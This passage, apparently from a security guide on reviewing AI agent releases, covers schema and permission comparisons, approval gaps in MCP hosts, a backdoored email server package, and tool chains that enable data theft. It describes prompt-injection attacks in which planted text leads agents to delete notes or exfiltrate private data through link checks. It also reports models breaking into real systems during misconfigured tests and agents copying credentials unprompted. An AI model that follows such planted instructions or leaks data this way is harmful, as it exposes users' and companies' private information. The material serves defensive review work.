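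Plugins in OpenAI's public directory follow a different procedure. According to *Upload and submit your plugin*, OpenAI scans each published server daily and puts eligible changes into use once they pass automated checks. If a check flags a change to a tool, ChatGPT keeps using the old definition. Previously, any change to a description or schema needed a new draft and another review, according to a reply to jbrodriguez, who had asked in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why a reworded description had not appeared in ChatGPT. A company that uses a plugin from the directory can't assume that a person has looked at its latest change, so it should save the tool list and compare versions itself.

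### Errors and weak points in the evidence

The researchers found a serious fault in SchemaCaps by testing it on artificial schemas small enough for a program to check every possible value and establish the right answer. Of 600 changes, 330 gave the agent more authority, and the version of the rule seen by the paper's reviewers automatically accepted 27 of those 330.

In 24 of the 27 cases, a schema that rejected unnamed arguments lost an argument that was required or had a default. Suppose a payment tool requires the agent to name the account it will pay from, and the next version drops that argument. The server now chooses the account. Neither the old rule nor the program that the researchers used to double-check the pilot checked for this. In the other three cases, a newly named argument went beyond the old limit on unnamed ones.

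Step 6 now covers both situations. With the fix, the rule accepted none of the 330 changes, and none of the 333 in a second set of tests. The fix changed none of the pilot's label-free figures. But the same generator produced both sets, so both could miss a case that nobody has thought of. The researchers also had to discard 326 changes with too many possible values to check, which leaves large schemas under-represented.

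The rule also depends on software called jsonsubschema to decide whether one set of values lies inside another. *Type Safety with JSON Subschema* (2019) reports that jsonsubschema could answer for 94% of 8,548 pairs of real schemas, all correctly, but Ameur and colleagues found wrong answers on 4 of 17 test questions. The software accepted a change that let a flag with a fixed value be either true or false. If the flag were called `skip_confirmation`, the agent could gain the power to turn off a safeguard without anyone being asked.

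They corrected this case and added a random search for counterexamples. Among 314 pairs where the right answer was no, the original software wrongly returned yes for 37, and the corrected version for none. In six of the pairs, only the random search caught the error, and a random search can miss counterexamples. A complete check may also be too slow. *JSON Schema Inclusion through Refutational Normalization* (2026) cites a proof that the problem is EXPTIME-hard, which means the time needed for the worst cases grows exponentially with the size of the schemas.

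Labelling arguments by name works poorly, although it would reduce the number of questions. About a quarter of the arguments the program flagged were not authority-bearing (a precision of 0.75). It found at most 60% of those that were (a recall of 0.60), and missed `saveScript` and `webhook.headers`, among others. In a staged test, it also missed the change of `env` from "test" to "test, production", because nothing in the name `env` indicates danger. A reviewer who searches a schema for words like "url" and "path" will make the same mistakes.

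The researchers labelled the arguments themselves. Two of them labelled 176 arguments separately and agreed on 84%, with a kappa score, which allows for chance agreement, of 0.67. A third settled the 29 disagreements, most of which came from one person's "unsure" answers about identifiers. The researchers had discarded a first round of labels because, in their view, it treated authority "too structurally". Someone from outside the project might draw the line elsewhere, which would change the figure of 76 but not the 412 widenings, since these don't depend on labels.

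The researchers wrote down their plan before collecting the data and saved a fingerprint of it, but they did not deposit it with anyone else, so readers have to trust them that the plan came first. They also revised several things after seeing results, including the program that classified the changes. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, drafted most of the paper and helped write the code under the researchers' direction, but they labelled the arguments without it.

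Nobody has tried the rule with real users. Its 645 questions come to about 31 a month across all 39 packages, and the researchers warn that this could still lead people to approve everything without reading it. They did not measure how many of the questions a user would consider unnecessary. In the artificial tests, the host asked questions about 46% of the changes that gave the agent nothing new, but that share depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose to generate.

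## Changes in access, approval and behaviour behind unchanged tools

Suppose version 9 of the support agent has the same tool definitions as version 8. A developer may still have given its payment key another scope, opened a network route, moved the agent to a different host, updated a server's code or switched to a new model. Comparing tool definitions would show none of these changes, so the reviewer has to check for them separately.

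### Credentials and scopes

When a key has a short list of named scopes, the reviewer can subtract the old list from the new one. Any scope that remains is a new capability if some tool can use it, and a generic tool usually can immediately. For example, adding permission to create coupons to the key behind Stripe's `stripe_api_write` would let the agent create coupons, although the tool's definition stays the same. If no tool can use the new scope, the agent can't do anything new yet, but the company should remove the scope before a later release uses it. The reviewer should also check which account the key gives access to, because a key for the live account can have the same scopes as a key for the test account.

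Cloud services have more complicated permissions. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a policy is a list of statements that allow or deny requests based on who is asking, the action, the resource and sometimes other conditions. AWS refuses a request unless at least one statement allows it and none denies it, so the effect of changing one statement depends on the others.

*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a program that compares what two access policies allow. Zelkova translates each policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows. A solver then either proves that one policy allows nothing beyond the other or finds a request that only the first policy allows. Some AWS customers had been searching their policies for risky patterns, such as wildcards, but this ignores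 how statements interact. Others had tried to list every possible request and found that there were too many.

The paper gives two policies for the files of a university course. Suppose the university replaces the first with the second:

old = (student ∧ exam) ∨ (assistant ∧ (exam ∨ answers))

new = (any file in the folder) ∧ ¬(student ∧ answers)

Under the old policy, students can read the exam, and teaching assistants can read the exam and the answers. Under the new one, anyone can read any file in the folder, except that students can't read the answers. The new policy grants no extra access only if

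new ⇒ old

holds for every request. It doesn't hold here, because a stranger can now read the class list. Someone who compared the wording might have thought the new policy was stricter, since it contains an explicit ban and the old one doesn't. Deleting text can also grant access. If an administrator removed that ban, the policy would be shorter and students could read the answers.

Wildcards make the worst cases of this problem extremely hard in theory, but Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of questions about real policies in under 160 milliseconds. AWS now offers customers a similar check, *CheckNoNewAccess*, which compares an existing policy with an updated one. AWS explains in a set of sample policies that the result is PASS if the update adds no access and FAIL if it does. A company can run the check whenever a developer proposes a code change, as AWS shows in an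 example workflow.

A FAIL doesn't indicate how serious the new access is. Permission to read one more log would produce the same FAIL as permission to delete a database. The AWS workflow therefore includes a second check for permissions the company considers critical, such as the ability to turn off logging.

The conference talk *Stop Guessing and Start Proving* argues that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for comparing policies, although its presenters used a solver in their simplified version. A company with two short policies could reasonably compare them by hand if it compares the requests they allow rather than just their text.

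### Policies that change during a session

Some agents work under a policy that changes during a task, so a reviewer can't compare every version in advance. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that sits between an agent and its tools and blocks any call that the current policy doesn't allow. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, then proposes updates as the agent learns more about the task.

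Progent uses a solver to sort these updates. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

and an expansion otherwise. An update that removes a hundred permissions and adds one is therefore an expansion. Progent applies narrowings automatically and refers expansions to an approver, so the set of allowed calls can only shrink between approvals.

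In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent mail to be posted to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The language model proposes letting the agent read mail, look up Slack details and post messages, which is an expansion. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the next update restricts posts to that name, which is a narrowing. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. If this leads the language model to propose letting the agent send email, the solver classes the update as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

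Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with planted instructions, and the share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. But they had set the approver to accept every expansion, to imitate a careless user, so the approval step can't have stopped any of these attacks. The protection came from the policies that the language model wrote. The first policy, without updates, brought the share down to 2.5%. Only 6% of updates were expansions, which suggests that a human approver could keep up with the requests.

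The approver and the fixed rules are the important settings for a release review. A company can have Progent send policy expansions to a person, refuse them all, accept them all, or accept them only for certain tools. It can also set fixed rules that forbid some calls, which no policy update can override. If a release switches the approver from a person to automatic acceptance, the agent can gain access, without anyone's approval, to any call that the fixed rules don't forbid. Each side effect this makes possible is a new capability, even if the policy at the start of a session is as narrow as before.

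### Network and sandbox reach

The reviewer should compare the addresses the agent's processes can contact and the files they can read or change. For address ranges, the reviewer again checks whether one set lies inside another. In an example from Backes and colleagues, the range 11.22.33.0/24 lies inside 11.22.0.0/16. The first covers 256 addresses and the second 65,536, so a developer could add more than 65,000 addresses by editing a few characters.

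An agent gains a new capability when any of its tools can send something to a newly reachable address, or when it gets permission to change files in another folder. Permission to read a folder changes nothing outside the agent, but it can expose the folder's contents to people who talk to the agent and couldn't previously read the folder themselves. For example, if the support agent gained access to internal notes about customers, a customer might get it to repeat them.

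The settings record what the agent is supposed to reach, but it may be able to reach more. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some of its models had broken into the systems of real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A reviewer can look for such errors by starting a harmless program in the agent's sandbox, under the same network rules, and trying a few things that should fail:

- contacting an outside address that is not on the list
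- contacting another machine on the company's own network
- looking up the name of an outside server, since a lookup can also carry data out
- reading a file outside the permitted folders.

Sometimes one of these attempts succeeds in both the old and the new version, which means the approved record was wrong even though the software hasn't changed. The reviewer should still report the access as new, because the baseline is what someone approved. The approver can then accept the access or have someone close it.

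### Approval

A server, like the host, can request a person's approval for a call. It does this through elicitation, MCP's term for sending the host a question for the user to answer. Whether the user is asked depends on both the server and the host. Yao and colleagues describe a server with a tool that deletes a whole database. The tool requests confirmation from the user, but goes ahead if the host can't show the request. By default, two popular applications, Cline and LibreChat, don't show these requests and don't request approval for calls themselves, so an agent in either one could delete the database without anyone's approval.

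To find out how common this is, they read the source code of servers and hosts. They took 1,000 server repositories from MCP's official registry: the 200 with the most GitHub stars and 800 others chosen at random. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. Two language models classified a sample of 366 suspicious tools, and a third settled their disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools. People checked 60 of the classifications and agreed with the type of confirmation in 58.

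An estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). Most of the rest have a `confirm` argument that the model can set by itself, and fewer than 1% ask a person. Of 168 tools that by default ask for confirmation through elicitation before a destructive action, 130 still run if the host can't relay the question.

Few hosts make up for this. The researchers examined 41 open-source hosts, of which 25 were applications and 16 were kits for building agents. By default, 32 have no approval step, including all 16 kits. Seven request approval before ordinary calls, among them VS Code and Google's Gemini CLI. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the tool's hints to determine whether a call needs approval, and Qwen Code uses a language model.

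These defaults explain the earlier figure of 60.7% for destructive tools that run without approval. The full results, with the kits included, are:

| What happens | 25 applications | All 41 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 31.9% | 19.5% |
| The server asks the user | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| The server refuses | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| A language model decides | 3.9% | 2.4% |
| The call runs without approval | 60.7% | 74.9% |

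The 60.7% in the last row depends heavily on which hosts the researchers chose. It is close to the share of those hosts with no approval step (16 of 25, or 64%), and it fell to 47.5% when the researchers added seven closed-source hosts, including Claude Code and Cursor. The figures also describe combinations of tools and hosts, not actual use, so a popular host counts as much as an obscure one. Some companies will have turned approval on.

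Yao and colleagues also compared the remedy described earlier, in which hosts ask unless a hint marks a tool as safe, with two others. For the 25 applications, they calculated:

| Change | Runs without approval | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Every host shows the server's questions | 56.7% | Slightly more questions about harmless tools |
| Every host asks unless a hint marks the tool as safe | 5.4% | Users answer questions in 82.6% of pairs with a harmless tool, up from 32.5% |
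| Every server refuses unless a person has answered it | 0% | The server refuses in 71.0% of pairs |

Showing the servers' questions achieves little because few servers ask any. Requiring every server to get an answer would make most destructive tools unusable, since most hosts can't relay the question. A server also can't detect whether the user has already approved the call in the host. Asking in the host works best, but the 5.4% figure is too optimistic because it leaves out destructive tools that the researchers' program failed to flag. Including them would raise the share across all 41 hosts to at least 10.6%. The study also didn't measure whether people pay attention when they have to decide, only whether they have to.

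Changing the host can remove a human approval step. Qwen Code's developers started from a copy of Gemini CLI and replaced its request for the user's approval with a decision by a language model. A company that switched from Gemini CLI to Qwen Code could lose its human check while keeping the same servers and tools. Running the same host unattended can also remove the check. Crush, a coding agent, asks the user in an interactive session but approves calls automatically in a non-interactive one. Codex CLI, by contrast, refused the researchers' test calls when nobody was there to approve them.

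An operation that used to need a person's approval and no longer does is a new capability, even though the agent has always had the tool. To find these, the reviewer can make the same call in the old and new set-ups, using test data, and note who has to agree and what happens if nobody answers. A `confirm` argument doesn't count as approval, because the model can set it itself. In one of the study's experiments, models read planted text containing an instruction to delete a note. The text didn't mention the argument, but in 127 of 169 attempts the model set it to true and deleted the note.

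### Server behaviour

A tool's behaviour can change while its definition stays the same. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists several ways this can happen. An attacker can add a back door to a server's code, redirect the server's address to another machine, or tamper with a package the server depends on. The attacker can also spread the change over many small updates, none of which looks alarming.

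The best-known case is postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark. Postmark states that it had nothing to do with the package. A developer had copied the company's own server from GitHub and published it on npm under the same name. According to The Hacker News (2025), he uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. That version had one new line of code, which added his address as a blind copy (BCC) recipient to every email an agent sent. These emails may have included invoices and password resets. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, also lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version in *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published on 26 September.

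Going by the dates above, the harmless versions of this tool lasted about two days, which is shorter than some accounts suggest. Koi, the security company that discovered the back door, warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious. Nobody has published a reliable count of the victims. Koi estimates that around 300 organisations were using the package, based on 1,500 downloads a week and a guess that 20% were in active use. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads. Koi sells a product that detects such changes, so it has an interest in making the threat sound large.

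The update was clearly a new capability, because it disclosed every email to someone who had not received them before. But several of the usual checks would have missed it:

| Check | Would it have revealed the change? |
|---|---|
| Comparing tool definitions | No, because only the code changed |
| Listing the server's network destinations | Probably not, because Postmark would have delivered the copy along with the original |
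| Looking at the email that arrived | No, because recipients can't see a blind copy |
| Comparing the code with the previous version | Yes, as one added line with an unfamiliar address |
| Comparing the code with Postmark's own repository | Yes, for the same reason |
| Sending a test email and reading the mail service's log | Yes, if the log lists blind copies |

Comparing the code would have been easiest, if someone had done it before installing the update. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. A company that installed updates automatically could have been sending copies of its email to a stranger throughout those eight days.

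A reviewer should record the exact version of each server and the packages it depends on, along with a fingerprint of the files. If the fingerprint changes, the evidence for the inventory entry is out of date, and someone has to read the changed code or repeat the tests. The change doesn't necessarily mean that the server has a new capability.

If another company runs the server, the reviewer may have no code to compare. The reviewer can repeat a fixed set of test calls and check their effects, but a server could behave well during the test and differently later. Public records offer limited help. In the official MCP registry, Kraishan found that 40.6% of servers with more than one version had changed their meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier. He proposes that the registry store the tool definitions of every version, publish the differences in a form hosts can read, and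 require new consent when a server moves to a different host. These measures would reveal many changes, but they would miss a line of code like the one in postmark-mcp, which changed neither the definition nor the address.

### Skills and prompts

The remaining changes affect what the agent tends to do with its tools. A skill is a folder of instructions for a particular kind of work, sometimes with scripts for the agent to run. The reviewer should treat a changed script like any other changed code, and a field that lists permitted tools like any other permission setting. Everything else in a skill or a prompt is text, and the reviewer has to judge how much changes to it affect the agent's behaviour.

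It can make a large one. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, collected the revision histories of 3,159 skills and found that 55% of revisions changed a rule or a procedure. They then built 80 tasks from rules that maintainers had added, such as an instruction to run a particular command. Each task required the new rule, but the request didn't mention it. Four agents attempted the tasks in a sandbox, once with the old version of the skill and once with the new one. The researchers recorded how often each agent took the required action:

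| Agent's model | Old skill | New skill |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 42% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 42% | 62% |
| Devstral Small | 44% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 81% |

The average increase was 23 percentage points. The agents had the same command line in both conditions, so the revision changed their behaviour without giving them new ways to act.

The effect is likely to be smaller in everyday use. Many products show the model only a skill's name and description, and load the instructions when the model requests them. The average increase fell to 12 points under that arrangement. Agents also don't always follow a rule they have read. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action 88% of the time after the rule had appeared on screen, and Qwen 3.5-27B did so 61% of the time. The researchers also estimate that the rule was relevant to only about a quarter of later code changes in the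 same area.

Deleting a rule can also change behaviour. In a simpler test, where models gave a single answer and took no action, removing a rule lowered the share of answers that followed it by 27 to 33 percentage points. The study doesn't establish whether deleting "never refund more than $50" from the support agent's prompt would have a similar effect. Its automatic check looked for particular words in the answer, which doesn't work well for prohibitions and permission rules, so the tests included relatively few of them.

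Deleting that sentence from the prompt does not create a new capability, because the sentence never prevented a larger refund. If the inventory lists it as a limit, the reviewer should correct the entry before comparing versions. The change should still be tested, since the agent may now issue larger refunds more often.

### Replacing the model

Reviewers may disagree most about a release that puts a better model behind the same tools. There is a good argument for calling this a new capability. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, a user asked an agent to list some notes and delete one of them. The list contained a planted instruction to delete another note as well. The researchers ran five inexpensive models with the same tools, 240 times each:

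| Model | Runs in which it deleted the other note |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 10 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 101 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 153 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 215 |

The software around the model made much less difference. Excluding DeepSeek, which never deleted the note, each of the four agent kits had a total between 105 and 126 out of 240. Someone who approved an agent with the first model in the table would get very different results with the last, and a review that reported "no new capabilities" could wrongly reassure them.

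The argument is stronger for general-purpose tools. An approver may have accepted a shell because the old model lost track of any task with more than a few steps. The inventory entry accurately covered everything the shell could do, but much of that was beyond the old model's ability. A more skilled model could make those uses a practical danger as soon as it replaced the old one.

However, a new model doesn't change what the agent is permitted to do. Any of the five models could have written the call that deleted the note, and the server would have accepted it. If replacing the model counted as a new capability, the reviewer would have to report every tool again with each model update. The approver would see the same long list every few months and might overlook a real addition, such as refunds. "Better" is also hard to define here. GPT-4o-mini is the oldest of the five and deleted the note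 most often, so an upgrade could just as well make an agent safer.

A workable rule is to add no new risk tag when only the model changes, but to require fresh behavioural tests before the release. Three situations need more than that:

- If a different company runs the new model, it will receive the conversations and tool results that went to the old provider. This is a new disclosure, so it counts as a new capability.
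- If the new model's provider adds tools of its own, such as a web search, each one needs an entry in the inventory.
- If someone approved a tool because of how the old model behaved, that approval no longer has a basis, and the approver should decide again.

The tests should concentrate on tools that can cause serious effects without a person's approval. The reviewer runs the old and new models on the same tasks, with the same prompts and skills, and includes both ordinary requests and planted instructions. The same tests are useful after a change to a prompt or a skill. Results from an earlier model are a poor substitute for testing the new one, even if both came from the same developer. Wang and colleagues found that older and newer generations responded about equally to an added rule, but this finding doesn't show how often each model does something harmful.

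Each test needs many runs, and a perfect score still leaves some doubt. If a model follows a planted instruction with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the true failure rate p is 1.2%, the chance of seeing no failures in n = 240 tests is about 5%. DeepSeek's zero failures are therefore compatible with a failure rate of around 1 in 80. This estimate applies only to instructions like the four kinds in the experiment, and an attacker would try others. If that rate is too high for a tool that moves money, more testing won't lower it, but the company can have the host ask a person to approve each call.

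## Capabilities that arise when tools are combined

The comparisons so far cover one tool, credential or setting at a time. Some dangers appear only when an agent can use several tools together, so a reviewer could check every row of the comparison and still miss them.

Suppose a company has an internal assistant that can read staff records and posts from the company's public forum, which another program copies into a database. The assistant answers employees in plain text and can't contact anyone outside the company. A developer then adds `check_link`, which takes a web address and reports whether the page still exists, so that the assistant can find broken links in forum posts. The tool changes nothing and returns only "yes" or "no". But a web address can contain data such as a salary, and whoever runs the server at that address can read it in the server's log. A stranger could now write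 a forum post that gets the assistant to send out staff records by checking addresses on the stranger's server.

### The three conditions for data theft

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker might control
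- a way to send data out.

The three conditions are enough for an attack because a language model can't reliably tell its user's instructions from instructions in a document it is reading. An attacker can plant instructions for the model to fetch private data and send it somewhere. The assistant already met the first two conditions, and `check_link` supplied the third.

Outward channels are easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, even just to load an image, and any link the user might click. A single server can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's MCP server could read public issues written by an attacker, read private repositories, and reveal their contents by creating pull requests (proposed changes to code).

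More often, the conditions come from different tools. Model Context Protocol therefore treats risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server, since everything the model has read can affect its later calls. A tool that searches email may be fine on its own but dangerous in the same session as a tool that posts to websites. *Trivial Trojans* (2025) demonstrates this with a weather server and a banking server. The weather server can't query the bank, but it can return text that instructs the model to do so, and the researchers used this to extract banking data.

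If users can add servers themselves, the reviewer can't know what a session will contain, so the safest assumption is that a user will eventually supply any missing condition.

### Comparing paths

A reviewer can look for dangerous combinations by drawing how data could move between tools:

1. Mark each operation in the inventory as a source of private data, a source of untrusted content, an outward channel or a converter. A converter turns data into something with a different effect, as a shell does when it runs text as a command. An operation can have several marks.
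2. Draw an arrow wherever the output of one operation could become the input of another.
3. Include arrows that pass through files, databases, the agent's memory and other agents.
4. Write on each arrow any limit that software enforces, such as an approval or a fixed list of destinations.
5. List the paths from private data to an outward channel, with the untrusted sources that could trigger each one.
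6. Do the same for the baseline, and keep the paths that appear only in the new version.

If N is the new inventory and B the baseline, the last step computes

new paths = paths(N) \ paths(B).

A path that has lost a limit, such as an approval, also counts as new.

*ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) automates part of this work. The program draws a direct arrow from one tool to another if the second can accept what the first returns, such as a web address, and an indirect arrow if the second can read or run something the first saves. These rules also connect tools that make no sense together, so a language model discards implausible chains. In 20 agent applications with 998 tools, the program extracted 2,388 chains that ended in a risky operation, such as running a command. The researchers checked 200 by hand and found every arrow correct in 183 (91.5%). They could not tell from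 this check how many chains the program had missed.

A reviewer should hesitate to discard strange chains of tools, because planted instructions can request a sequence that no ordinary user would want. Two tools can be chained even if their formats don't match, since the model can rewrite text it has read to fit any free-text argument. An argument with a short list of permitted values is much safer, though it can still leak a little data. With 16 permitted values, each call can carry four bits, so leaking a salary would take several calls.

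### Six combinations, one finding

For the internal assistant, the marks are:

| Tool | Mark |
|---|---|
| `read_contract` | Private data |
| `read_sales` | Private data |
| `read_staff_record` | Private data |
| `read_review` | Untrusted content |
| `read_forum_post` | Untrusted content |
| `check_link` (new) | Outward channel |

A review or a forum post could each trigger the theft of any of the three kinds of private data, so the number of combinations is

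baseline: 3 × 2 × 0 = 0

new version: 3 × 2 × 1 = 6.

All six paths depend on `check_link`, and the company could close them all by removing the tool or restricting it to the company's website. The approver should therefore see a single finding: "Text in a review or forum post could cause the assistant to send contracts, sales figures or staff records to any web server." The six paths belong in the attached evidence.

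Grouping matters more in larger systems. In *AgentFlow*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) searched the source code of 5,399 agent projects for paths from prompts to sensitive tools and found 4,357 in 238 projects, or about 18 per affected project.

Paths should stay separate if they need different decisions. If the same release also let the assistant read medical notes, the number of combinations would rise from six to eight. The approver might accept the link checker but not the access to medical notes, so that access needs its own finding. If the assistant could already email anyone, `check_link` would still add six paths, but they would matter less because the same data could already leave by email.

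### Other dangerous combinations

Data theft is not the only effect that tools can produce together. A reviewer should look for at least four other combinations.

**Writing code and running it.** In an example from Wu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a fix for a bug. The agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step fits the request, but together they let text written by a stranger run as a program. The researchers tested the chains they had extracted and confirmed 365 vulnerabilities, 302 of which required more than one tool.

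A tool that changes permissions can let an agent use another tool that was previously blocked. Suppose an agent has a tool for deleting records but lacks the administrator role needed to use it. The agent is then given a tool for managing staff accounts, which can assign roles. If it can assign itself the administrator role, it can now delete records, even though nobody changed the deletion tool.

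An agent might save an instruction from a web page to its memory and act on it a week later, when nothing may indicate that a stranger wrote it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) includes this kind of delayed reuse, across sessions or agents, in a benchmark of 400 scenarios. Content marked as untrusted should therefore keep that mark when the agent saves it.

**Handing a task to an agent with more access.** *AgentFlow* gives the example of a research agent that can only search the web itself but can pass work to a second agent that sends email. Sending requires approval, drawn as a separate point between the second agent and its email tool. If a release removed this approval, the research agent's own tools would be unchanged, but a web page it read could lead to an unapproved email.

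Some effects require several things at once, and simple arrows can't represent this. Suppose an agent can enter payments but not approve them, and a release lets it approve them too. Approval alone would only let it release payments that staff had entered. With both, it can pay anyone. If R gives everything an agent can reach from a set of capabilities, then

R({enter}) = {enter}

R({approve}) = {approve}

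R({enter, approve}) = {enter, approve, pay anyone}.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two sets of capabilities can each be safe and still reach a forbidden result together. His method starts with an agent's capabilities, applies every rule whose conditions are all met, adds the results, and repeats until nothing changes. A reviewer could do this for both versions of an agent and compare the results. But someone has to write the rules, and a combination nobody thought of won't have one. Spera's company also has an interest in the method, which is the subject of a provisional patent.

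A simpler option is to decide which tools may follow which. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes marking every ordered pair of tools "allow", "deny" or "audit". For 20 tools, this means 400 decisions. The three conditions are also hard to express as rules about pairs. To stop `check_link` from sending out staff records, the company would have to ban it after every call to `read_staff_record`, even in sessions where the assistant had read nothing untrusted.

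### Measured risks in tool combinations

Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, looked for the three conditions in 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers. A language model read each tool's description and marked whether it could fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. Going by the judgements of three human reviewers, 85.5% of the model's positive marks were correct, and it found 98.0% of the tools it should have marked.

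This stage identified 5,666 tools as potentially risky, and tests confirmed 1,062 of them, or 8.7% of all the tools. Some of the others may also be risky but went unconfirmed because many servers needed accounts or software that the researchers couldn't set up. Only two servers had confirmed tools of all three kinds, so someone who reviewed each server separately would rarely see all three together.

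The researchers then built ten chains, nine of them from tools on different servers, and tried each ten times with confirmations turned off. Nine chains leaked private data at least once, and 36 of the 100 attempts succeeded. The chain that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a tool for naming music collections, which suggests that unrelated tools are harder to exploit together.

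As in the note-deletion experiment by Yao and colleagues, the results depended heavily on the model. In a second test with one chain, three wordings of the attack and five host applications, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each resisted all 75 attempts, while the attack usually succeeded against DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three wordings are too few to show that the first two models would resist a determined attacker.

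Data can also leak without an attacker. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) planted fake credentials in files, databases and web pages, then gave five models ordinary office and programming tasks. A program searched the models' later tool calls for those credentials. On tasks that didn't require copying a credential, the models still did so in 11.5% to 41.3% of runs.

How often GPT-5.4 copied credentials depended heavily on the path. Including tasks that required copying, it did so in 74.4% of runs that moved data from a browser to local storage and 2.6% of runs that turned files into documents. The study could detect only exact copies, and most of these ended up in local files or databases, not with a stranger. But a new path from private data to an outward channel deserves a finding even when the agent reads nothing untrusted, because the agent could send the data by mistake.

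A path search produces fewer false alarms when it takes existing safeguards into account. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a program that traces untrusted text through automated jobs on GitHub. The program reported 519 dangerous paths, of which the researchers confirmed 496 and rejected 23. They also found 13 that it had missed. When they turned off its analysis of guards, the conditions that can stop a path, it reported 881 paths. A reviewer who leaves limits off the arrows can expect a similar increase in false alarms.

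### ChainCaps

Software can also block dangerous combinations while the agent runs. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between an agent and its servers and gives each piece of data a budget listing where the data may still go. Each item in the budget pairs an operation with a scope, such as sending to one web address or writing to one folder.

In the paper's example, an agent summarises a salary spreadsheet together with public industry figures. The salaries may only be displayed to the user, while the public figures may also be sent out. If a tool t produces y from the inputs x₁ to xₖ, the budget of y is

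B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the widest budget that the tool's output may have. The summary can therefore be displayed but not emailed. An intersection never adds anything, so the agent can't regain permission to send data by summarising or reformatting it.

ChainCaps can't determine which text the model used to write a call, so it treats everything the model has read as a possible source. This causes false alarms. In a set of difficult but harmless tasks, the false-alarm rate was 45%, but fell to 20% when the program started afresh for each task.

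The researchers tested five models on 56 attacks and 26 harmless tasks, three times each. Attacks succeeded in 25.2% to 67.8% of attempts without ChainCaps and in 0% to 4.8% with it, depending on the model. The models still completed 96% to 100% of the harmless tasks. Some of the attacks that still succeeded used a script written to run later or passed data through a shell, where ChainCaps couldn't follow it. The researchers chose tasks that concentrate on dangerous combinations, so the rates without protection are a poor guide to ordinary use.

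These results depend on accurate manifests, which list each tool's sources, effects and budgets. In a separate test, the quality of the manifests made a large difference:

| Manifests | Attacks blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by experts | 100% | 100% |
| Written with a checklist | 90.9% | 100% |
| Naive | 27.3% | 50% |

The percentages in the middle column would fit a test of only 11 attacks, so they are probably rough. But they suggest that a company that installs ChainCaps still needs to review combinations of tools. The manifests also become part of the action surface. If a developer adds "send to any address" to the budget for salaries, the agent gains a way to send out salary data even though no tool has changed.

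### Agents with a shell or a browser

If the baseline agent has a shell, comparing paths will find almost nothing new, whatever the developer adds, because nearly every path already exists. Zhao and colleagues found that a single tool, `execute-command`, could fetch an attacker's text, read private files and send them out. A browser with saved logins can do much the same.

This is a good objection to comparing paths between named tools, but a shell or browser can still gain access to new data or new destinations. The reviewer should compare those instead. If D is the set of data the agent can read and A the set of addresses it can contact, the new combinations are

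(D_N × A_N) \ (D_B × A_B).

Suppose a coding agent's shell can read one repository and contact two of the company's own servers, so there are two pairs of data source and destination. A new release then adds a folder of customer records and access to a public code-hosting site. That makes 2 × 3 = 6 pairs, four of them new. The customer records can go to any of the three destinations, and the repository can go to the public site.

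The risk of a destination depends on who can collect data there as well as who runs it. The code-hosting site may be reputable, but an attacker can open an account on it and put the account's login details in the planted instructions. The list of permitted addresses would then offer little protection, because it would allow uploads to the attacker's account as well as the company's.

If the shell can already read every file and contact every address, even this comparison will show no changes until the company gives the agent more data. The agent can then send the contents of each new folder or database anywhere on the internet as soon as it can read them. The company can fix this by tightening the sandbox or the network rules, as it would for an inventory entry that is too broad.

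## Sorting new capabilities into risk tags

After comparing versions and searching for dangerous paths, the reviewer has a list of new capabilities, some from a single tool and others from a combination of tools. A risk tag is a short label for the kind of consequence a capability could have, such as "moves money". The approver will probably read the tags before anything else, so a vague tag can hide a serious change.

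### What makes a tag useful

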